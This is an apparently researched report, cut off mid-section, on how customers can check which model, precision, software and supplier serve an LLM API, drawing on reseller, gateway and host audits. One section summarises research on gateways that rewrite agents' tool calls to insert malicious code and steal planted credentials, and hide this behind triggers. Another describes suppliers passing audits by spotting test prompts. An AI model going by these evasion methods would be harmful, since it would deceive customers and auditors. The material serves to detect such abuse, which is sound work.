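# Verifying what model, hardware and supplier lie behind an AI interface

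## What lies behind a model's name, and what would count as verifying it?

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for a named model and returns its outputs. A supplier runs the model on computers it owns or rents. The supplier may be the developer that trained the model or another company that hosts a copy. Verifying a model means checking a claim about the supplier's system, such as that it runs the advertised model or that it has not changed since last month.

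A customer sends a request naming a model and gets text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on recognising models from very short answers, points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model wrote the text. Suppliers have a motive to cheat, since a smaller model costs less to run, and researchers have found commercial endpoints whose outputs do not fit the advertised model. Substitution can also be innocent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions suppliers that send requests to a different variant of a model when the right one is overloaded.

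### One request, from the user to the chip and back

Suppose a user asks for Llama 3.3 70B and sends the prompt "The capital of France is". Meta, the model's developer, has published its weights, the roughly 70 billion trained numbers that define the model together with its architecture. Any company with enough chips can download the weights and sell access to the model.

The request may go first to a gateway, a service that accepts requests for many models and passes them on to other suppliers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation explains how one such gateway chooses a supplier. The gateway scores the model's suppliers on measured price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, usually one whose score is close to the best. If that supplier fails, another takes over unless the user has switched this off. Identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore reach different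 companies.

The supplier processes the request with its serving stack, which consists of the software, settings and chips that turn weights and a request into an output. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how a request moves through vLLM, an open-source serving program. The server splits the prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. If the supplier runs several copies of the model, a load balancer picks the least busy one. A scheduler then groups the request with other customers' requests into a batch, because the chip has to read all the weights from memory at each step and can serve many requests with one reading. The chip runs the forward pass, a long series of multiplications using the weights that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary.

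The server turns these scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that many suppliers let the user choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the server takes the top one. Otherwise it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones. It adds the token to the text and repeats the pass for the next token until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit, then returns the text. Some suppliers attach log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6.

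Suppliers can save a good deal of money through quantization, which means storing or computing with the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so a quantized model fits on fewer chips. Quantization also introduces rounding errors, which shift every score a little.

### What the name leaves out

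A user might want to know which weights produced a reply, their numerical precision, the software and hidden instructions used with them, the chips they ran on, where those chips were, and which company ran the model. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the label remained GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they were using.

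A change of precision is harder to notice. Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where it scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% in an 8-bit version. OpenRouter lets customers filter suppliers by precision, and one of the options is "unknown".

The software that runs a model can change its answers, even on the same type of chip. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the model split evenly between Yes and No with the serving program SGLang, but Yes rose to 56% with another program, TensorRT-LLM. Hidden instructions have cruder effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, without changing the layer that runs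 the model. (A system prompt is text that the supplier places ahead of whatever the user writes.) According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one later evaluation showed a 3% drop from the change, which the company reversed after four days.

Chips differ in how they order and round arithmetic. Wimbauer and colleagues computed a sum whose exact value is 1 and got 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences are part of ordinary service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Claude running on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Location can also vary under the same model name. OpenRouter's business customers can send a request to a European or an American address, which keeps the computation in that region.

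Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and which company they use can matter even when the model is the same. Anthropic reported that a routing fault in August 2025 sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in the worst hour, while the peak on Amazon's service was 0.18%.

Whether a change amounts to a different model depends on what the supplier promised. A customer served an 8-bit version has a stronger complaint if they paid for 16-bit weights than if they bought "Llama 70B" with no further detail. Ristea and Mavroudis use a broad definition that includes anything that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, such as prompts, filters and hardware. That definition suits a safety auditor, but a customer worried about overcharging will probably care most about weights and precision.

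### Four tasks that go by the name of verification

Sometimes a tester has no claim to check and wants to identify an unknown model from a list of candidates. For example, developers put unreleased models online under code names, and *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) sets out a procedure for identifying these previews. If the true model is missing from the list, the best match will be wrong unless the method allows the answer "none of these". The developer may also have trained away the stylistic habits that would identify the model.

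Testing equality starts from a claim. The supplier says that an endpoint serves model X, and the tester has a reference model, a copy or endpoint that the tester trusts to be X. Cai and colleagues write the problem as a choice between two hypotheses about the probability P of answer y to prompt x:

H0: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x

H1: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some prompts x

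P_spec belongs to the specified model and P_actual to whatever the supplier runs. This task is easier than naming the model because the tester does not need to guess what the substitute is.

A tester can detect a change without a reference model by comparing an endpoint with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with prompts for which the model's top two or more tokens are nearly tied, so that a slight shift in the system alters the answer. Passing such a check does not show that the endpoint serves the model it names, since a supplier that has served an 8-billion-weight model under the name of a 70-billion-weight one since the first day will always pass. An alarm does not prove that the model was swapped, either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a change at one endpoint where the returned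 tokens differed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software labels tokens. Ristea and Mavroudis add that tools for telling models apart tend to pool many observations, which averages out the variation within one model that a drift detector needs to pick up.

All of this concerns how an endpoint tends to behave. Proving that a particular answer came from particular weights is a separate, stricter task. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced them. Statistics on later outputs could hardly settle that, because many models could produce any given reply, and a supplier that uses the right model for 95% of requests may have used another for the one in question. Proof requires evidence that ties the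 answer to the weights at the time the supplier produces the answer, such as an attestation, which is a statement signed by a chip about the hardware and software it is running.

### What the tester can get hold of

Every customer can collect text, but only some suppliers return log-probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' survey from March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 likeliest tokens, Together.ai for a single token, and Anthropic and Mistral for none. Log-probabilities greatly reduce the number of requests a test needs, because one request shows how likely the model was to say Yes. Without them, the tester must repeat the question and count the answers, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) does for endpoints that return only text. With a hundred repetitions, the estimate of a probability near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, almost as large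 as the six-point gap between the two serving programs in the World Cup example. Suppliers can also withdraw information. Several large ones removed or restricted a feature for adjusting the odds of chosen tokens after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full scores.

If a model's weights are published, a tester can run a private reference copy as often as the budget allows and calculate how probable any received answer was under those weights. For closed models, an outsider's best reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, which the outsider has to trust.

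Even a tester who has the weights cannot rely on checking that the outputs match. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero and compared the answers with those of their own copies of two models. The outputs never matched exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the main reason why even a single endpoint that serves the model it names can return different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In common serving software, the order depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment.

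If the supplier cooperates, a verifier can also use internal records, statements signed by the chips, or a commitment, which is a short published value that binds the supplier to particular weights without revealing them. Many auditing methods assume such help, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) objects that hosted services do not offer it. Someone who physically inspects a data centre can see where it is and what chips it holds, but cannot tell from the outside of a rack which weights are in memory.

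### False alarms, power and a limit on every test

Because honest endpoints vary, a test on outputs can flag an honest supplier or miss a real substitution. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test flags an honest supplier, and power is the chance that it flags a real substitution.

For example, a reference model might answer Yes to a question half of the time, and a cheaper substitute 70% of the time. The tester asks the question 20 times and flags the endpoint if at least 15 answers are Yes. This test flags an honest endpoint about 2% of the time (the false-alarm rate) and the substitute about 42% of the time (the power), so it misses the substitute more often than not. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises the power to 61% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 6%. More repetitions improve both. With 100 repetitions and a threshold of 59, the false-alarm rate is about 4% and the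 power about 99%.

A flag's reliability also depends on how common cheating is. If 10 of 1,000 endpoints use the substitute, the 20-question test with a threshold of 15 will flag about 4 of them, along with about 20 honest ones.

A test's power is always its power to detect a particular substitute. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish smaller models from their 8-bit versions by comparing text, allowing a false-alarm rate of 5%. The power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which would mean that the test flags the substitute no more often than the original. *KBF* (2026), which probes facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, reports catching all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms on controls. Both results can be right, because an 8-bit copy of a model resembles the original far more closely than a different model does.

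Another difficulty is that the hypothesis H0, read strictly, is false for almost any honest supplier whose software or chips differ from the tester's. With enough queries, a sensitive test will reject it. Cai and colleagues warn that measured distances between copies of the same model can be quite large even at a reputable supplier. Testers therefore have to decide how much difference to tolerate, ideally by measuring how much honest suppliers' endpoints differ from one another.

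A test that uses only outputs and response times cannot distinguish two systems if both respond to every possible series of requests with the same distribution of outputs and response times, even if their models or hardware differ. The test will flag both systems equally often, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. Nearly identical systems are also hard to distinguish. Suppose that, for every prompt, the two systems differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, and that each reply is independent of earlier requests. Then n queries give a power of at most the false-alarm rate plus n × δ. If δ is one in 10,000 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a thousand queries give a power of at most 15%.

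A dishonest supplier can pass a test with an imitation that is far from perfect. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a supplier that knows which prompts a tester will use and tunes a new system to match the old one on those prompts, so that even an unlimited number of queries fails to reveal the change. A simpler method is to recognise the test prompts and pass them to the genuine model. This is why *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

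The limit matters little to a customer who cares only about the quality of the answers, since a system with the same distribution of answers is just as good. It matters more to someone who needs to know where the chips are or who handles the data. If a reseller forwards every request to the developer's own endpoint, the customer gets the developer's text, perhaps a little later, and can't tell from it who else has read the prompt.

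## How often do resellers and hosts serve something else?

Several groups have bought access to models from resellers, gateways and independent hosts, and compared the answers with those from the developer's official endpoint. Some found mismatches at nearly half of the endpoints they tested. But they mostly tested sellers that were popular, cheap or easy to sign up with, and many of the mismatches could have causes other than a swapped model.

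### Unofficial resellers in academic research

OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, but unofficial resellers sell access there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They define a shadow API as a service that sells access under its own credentials, gets around regional restrictions and does not disclose where it sends requests. The definition excludes gateways such as OpenRouter, which document their routing.

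The team began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API. In 21 of them, the code pointed to a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 resellers, labelled A, E and H, choosing them because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller, for a total of 24 endpoints. On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy was lower than at the official endpoints by 2.6 percentage points at E, 6.5 at H and 9.8 at A. Some individual gaps were far larger. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition,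 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through A than through the official endpoint. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

The safety tests used harmful requests disguised with known tricks, and another model scored how harmful each answer was. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. Other differences ran the opposite way. On encoded requests, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through A and 0.02 through OpenAI, though both figures are tiny.

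The team checked which models were answering with LLMmap, a program that sends specially written prompts and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so chance errors are unlikely to account for that many mismatches.

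Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a small open-weight model from another developer. In the most convincing case, the model that reseller H sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, although H charged 9% more than OpenAI. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 43% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45% for GPT-4o mini, and 3% on the AIME mathematics problems, against 14%. A customer who did not need difficult mathematics might therefore never have noticed the difference.

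Two of the other cross-developer matches are harder to believe. What resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 results on AIME. A model with 9 billion weights could hardly score that high. Perhaps the resellers used a stronger model that was missing from LLMmap's list, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings, and GLM-4-9B was just the nearest entry.

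The remaining seven matched another model from the same developer. In four of these, the match was larger or newer than the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would not do that, so a mislabelled connection or a confusion between similar models seems more likely.

A correct match did not guarantee normal behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own name at all three resellers, despite its collapse on the medical exam. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. But their own statistical comparison found no difference between the official and resold answers on AIME, where reduced reasoning should do the most harm. The three resellers also agreed with Google on nearly the same share of medical answers, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may have bought from the same upstream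 supplier, or the official and resold requests may have differed in some setting.

The audit therefore gives strong evidence of different outputs and reasonable evidence of a different model at a few endpoints, but it does not establish that anyone meant to deceive. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a fingerprint contradicts the advertised name, but they state that the term does not refer to the operator's intent.

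### Gateways: downgrades, lost memory and bills

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which it does not name. The researchers first put 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography to 24 models through the developers' own endpoints. Each model had to list its reasoning steps before giving a final answer. The researchers trained a classifier for each model on features such as correctness, number of steps and answer length. They then asked the gateways the same questions and counted how many answers the classifiers attributed to the advertised model.

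For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of official answers. Three of the nine gateways that offered the model scored 94% or more, but others scored 48%, 35% and 13%. The gateway that scored 35% for GPT-5 scored 86% for GPT-4o and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a gateway's good result for one model is weak evidence about its other models.

Lin and colleagues interpret the low scores as signs of silent downgrades. A score of 13% makes a different model likely, but it does not mean that the gateway replaced 87% of requests. The classifiers were trained on answers from official endpoints, so a gateway that adds its own instructions or limits reasoning length could lower the score while using the right model.

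The team also checked whether models were switched mid-conversation. It told each model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, changed the favourite to Transformers partway through, and asked about both facts at the end of 25 turns. Through OpenAI, GPT-4o passed all three memory checks in all five runs, and every reply carried the same configuration code, which OpenAI attaches to identify the system behind the reply. Through one gateway, the model passed the first check in three of the five runs, the second in one and the third in two, and the replies carried four different codes. The gateway may have switched models or cut early turns from the conversation to save tokens.

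Bills were more often correct. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices implied, one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. Overcharging does not show which model answered, however, and irregular response times are also weak evidence. The gateway with the most erratic times on mathematics questions had the lowest recognition score for GPT-4o, at 47%, but the second most erratic had one of the highest, at 93%.

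In a more recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 to see whether price predicted problems. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each question five times. They flagged seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy in their 24 endpoints, but these came from three resellers, so the study could easily have missed a link.

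A low price may have other explanations. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some sellers pool free credits from developers or resell the unused quotas of other accounts. Their customers may get the genuine model, but on an account that the developer could close at any time.

Wu and colleagues measured some very large gaps. At one gateway, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official endpoint. A different model or hidden instructions could cause this. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. Five gateways also reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official endpoint for identical requests. Two of them counted 4,416 tokens for a question that measured 36 officially. The five gateways had either added a long system prompt or inflated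 the count. At one of them, the researchers could check the account balance, which showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of gateway and model. The test flagged nine both times, five only the first time and two only the second. At one of the newly flagged gateways, requests for GPT-6 Astra sometimes returned the claim that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes returned the correct answer to the same question. That would happen if some requests went to an older model.

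A gateway that the test doesn't flag may still be substituting another model for some answers. The researchers simulated partial substitution by mixing answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same developer. The test raised a flag in only 4% of simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it supplied half.

### Gateways that attack their customers

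The plainest evidence of bad intent comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which examined 28 gateways bought from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones found in public communities. The study looked at tool calls, not at which models the gateways served. Tool calls are the structured instructions a model sends to have the customer's software run a command, install a program or look something up. A gateway can read and rewrite these instructions before they reach the customer.

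One paid and eight free gateways inserted malicious code. Seventeen used Amazon cloud login details that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. A software error might garble a command, but it is unlikely to replace it with an attacker's command or transfer money out of a wallet.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how two of the gateways concealed the attack. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the customer's software ran commands without asking for approval and the project was written in one of two programming languages. A supplier could use the same kind of trigger to hide a model substitution from a short test.

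The share of gateways that inserted code, about 2%, doesn't indicate how many swapped models, because a thief may well serve the genuine model. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. Some of that traffic may have come from a reseller's paying customers, who would have received the model they asked for through a stolen key.

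### Hosts of open-weight models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 models and soon received complaints that tool calls failed at other hosts. It responded with a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the replies with those of the official endpoint.

The test first measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official endpoint also made, and recall is the share of the official endpoint's calls that the host also made. The score, called F1, combines them:

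F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is unrealistic because the model samples its answers at random. Moonshot ran its own K2 0905 endpoint several times and got an average F1 of 84% and a low of 82.7%, so it accepts anything above 80%. The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the format specified in the request, for instance by including every required field.

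These are some of the results for K2 0905 on November 15, 2025:

| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Tool calls | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
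| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Nebius made only half as many tool calls as the official endpoint, which would be a serious fault for an automated coding assistant. Groq formatted every call correctly but often differed from the official endpoint on when to make one. Together and three other companies scored between 72% and 73% on formatting. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73% in the same test, so the four companies may simply have been running similar software without an extra safeguard for the format.

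The results also varied between models at the same host. DeepInfra formatted all its calls correctly with K2 0905 but only 87% with K2 Thinking, a sister model that Moonshot tested on the same day. Together's rate was higher with K2 Thinking (85%) than with K2 0905 (72%). Mistakes in setting up particular models would explain this better than a general policy of serving cheaper weights.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it ranks, but it has published the program and half of the test requests, so others can repeat the comparison. However, a host could tune its system to the published requests. The test also wasn't meant to identify weights, so a quantized copy that still calls tools properly would pass.

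The company has since released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. The verifier therefore first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then tests image reading, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that doesn't show in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

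### The right weights with the wrong software

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of getting Kimi K2 to work, shows how badly a genuine model can perform. The engineer loaded Moonshot's published weights for K2 0905 into vLLM and ran Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests. The vLLM copy produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official endpoint.

Three software faults were responsible. One involved the chat template, a set of formatting rules supplied with the model. Serving software uses it to turn the conversation into a single text, with markers that show who is speaking. K2's template could add a marker for the start of the model's reply, but only if the software passed it a setting to do so. vLLM did not pass on this setting because, for security reasons, it dropped any setting that the template's code did not explicitly declare. Without the marker, the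 model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

The second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message had called a tool and contained no other text. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. The template was written for ordinary text, so it inserted the structure's code into the prompt, which confused the model.

The third fault occurred when vLLM parsed the model's output. K2 labels each tool call with an identifier that should begin with "functions". If an earlier message contained an identifier in another style, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied that style. vLLM's parser could not read the resulting identifier and discarded the whole call, even when the rest was correct. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

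After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed. The F1 score reached 83.6%, about what the official endpoint scores when compared with itself. In some of the failed calls, the model had called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. The official score of 100% therefore depends partly on software that does not come with the weights.

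To a user, the first vLLM run would have looked like a much weaker model. Smaller differences between hosts are common. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of suppliers offering the same model and flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which it attributes to quantization and low-level software.

### Why there is no market-wide rate

The rate of substitution in the shadow API audit depends on what is counted. There were fingerprint mismatches at 11 of 24 endpoints (46%), but only 4 of the 24 (17%) matched another developer's model. All three resellers had at least one mismatch. The 24 endpoints are also not independent, since one reseller's habits affect eight of them.

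None of these samples represents the market. Zhang and colleagues found their services through academic code and decline to extend the results to the 14 they did not audit. Wu and colleagues enlarged their low-price group after a pilot study of low-price gateways and left out sellers that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface. According to Crosley, most of the 428 gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover services for large companies. Moonshot tested hosts of its own models.

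Combining the studies would not solve the problem, because they measured different things. They can also overstate or understate how often substitution happens, because hidden instructions and software faults can make an honest supplier appear to have switched models, while partial substitution with a similar model often goes undetected.

Estimating a market-wide rate would require a random sample of sellers or, better, of requests, since one gateway with millions of customers matters more than a hundred that hardly anyone uses. For that, researchers would need a reasonably complete list of sellers and an estimate of each one's traffic. They would also need to update the list constantly, because four of the 17 shadow APIs had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

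## Does one model name always lead to the same system?

Audits of resellers usually compare them with the developer's official endpoint. But official endpoints change too, sometimes between one request and the next, while the model name stays the same. Most of these changes are ordinary engineering, and some are mistakes that take the supplier weeks to find.

### Stable names and moving names

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. A model name leads to a configuration of weights, prompts, software and hardware. A name is stable over a context, such as a period, a country or a group of customers, if it leads to the same configuration throughout:

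r(i; c) = s for every c in C

Here i is the name, r is whatever mechanism leads from the name to the system, C is the context, c is one occasion within C, and s is a single configuration. A name can be stable for one customer over an afternoon but not over a year or across continents.

General model names such as gpt-4o resemble branch names in Git, which tracks versions of code. A branch name points to a new version after each update. Dated model names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 resemble Git's tags, which are supposed to keep pointing to one version, but someone can move them. Neither kind of model name works like a Git commit identifier, which is computed from the commit's content and so always leads to the same code.

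DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the name deepseek-chat led to at least ten different models between May 2024 and April 2026, two of which arrived a week apart. A name that includes a version number can also be reassigned. In April 2026, deepseek-v4-flash led to a preview model. From July 31 it led to a model with the same architecture but new training, and since September 10 it has led to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

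A change in the system behind a model name matters to anyone who relies on an earlier test. Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim like "model X refuses harmful requests" into two parts: that some system refused them in a test, and that people who now use the name X reach that system. The first part can be true and the second false. A researcher who then fails to reproduce the result cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the methods differed or the system changed. An auditor who approved a model before its release has a similar problem, because the public may be using a different system.

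Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but their definition leaves open which differences are material. If any difference in chips or software counted, hardly any large service would have a stable name.

### OpenAI's configuration codes

Replies from OpenAI's older interface can include a short code, in a field called system_fingerprint, that can help customers tell whether the system behind a model name has changed. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the code identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind the reply. It changes when the customer alters the request's settings or when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which the company thought might happen "a few times a year".

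Ristea and Mavroudis checked how stable the codes were between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in rounds of 100 requests, using one account in the United States. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed (a number that controls the random draws). They collected 69,600 codes, or 11,600 per name.

| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
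|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Nothing on the customer's side had changed, so the variation must have come from OpenAI. Even the dated model name that varied least returned 37 codes in two months.

That does not mean 37 models were answering, because a new server setting might produce a new code without affecting any answer. OpenAI does not publish exactly what makes a code change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* followed gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its log-probabilities. A few months later, requests to the same name returned 129 codes. The periods differ, but both findings would make sense if OpenAI rotates requests among many configurations that give nearly the same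 output.

The codes do carry some information. Of the 137 codes that appeared under gpt-4o, 121 also appeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which says the general name led to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name.

But the supplier writes the field. OpenAI could replace the weights without changing the code, or change only the code, and a dishonest gateway could make one up. The field can help customers notice changes if they trust OpenAI, but it is poor evidence against a supplier suspected of lying. The study also weakens one sign of switching from the gateway audit by Lin and colleagues. They saw four codes through one gateway, which would be unremarkable in the 2026 data. The gateway's failed memory checks are better evidence of switching. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left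 it out of its newer interface.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three separate infrastructure faults and described them in a postmortem that September. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations, so a fault may affect only some of a model's customers.

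The first fault began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

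The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

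The third bug affected how the TPUs picked the next token. The software has to find the most probable tokens before it draws one, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the error. In late August, engineers rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

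Anthropic gives no percentages for the second and third faults, but says that neither affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic had more access than any outside tester would have, but it still needed weeks to diagnose the problems. Its benchmarks missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early misrouting would also have been hard to see in average scores. It affected 0.8% of requests, so even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score of 80% would have fallen only to about 79.4%. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints described different symptoms on different platforms, and when they increased sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive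 tests and continuous checks on the servers that customers use.

Claude Code had similar problems in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they came from three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting different users at different times. One of them changed the default amount of reasoning. The changes did not affect the weights or the API, so a tester who queried the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first.

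### How often endpoints drift

Drift is a change over time in the system behind an unchanged name, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Outsiders can measure some of it without the supplier's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers queried 189 endpoints at ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the log-probabilities. They compared each day's averages with the next day's, and counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

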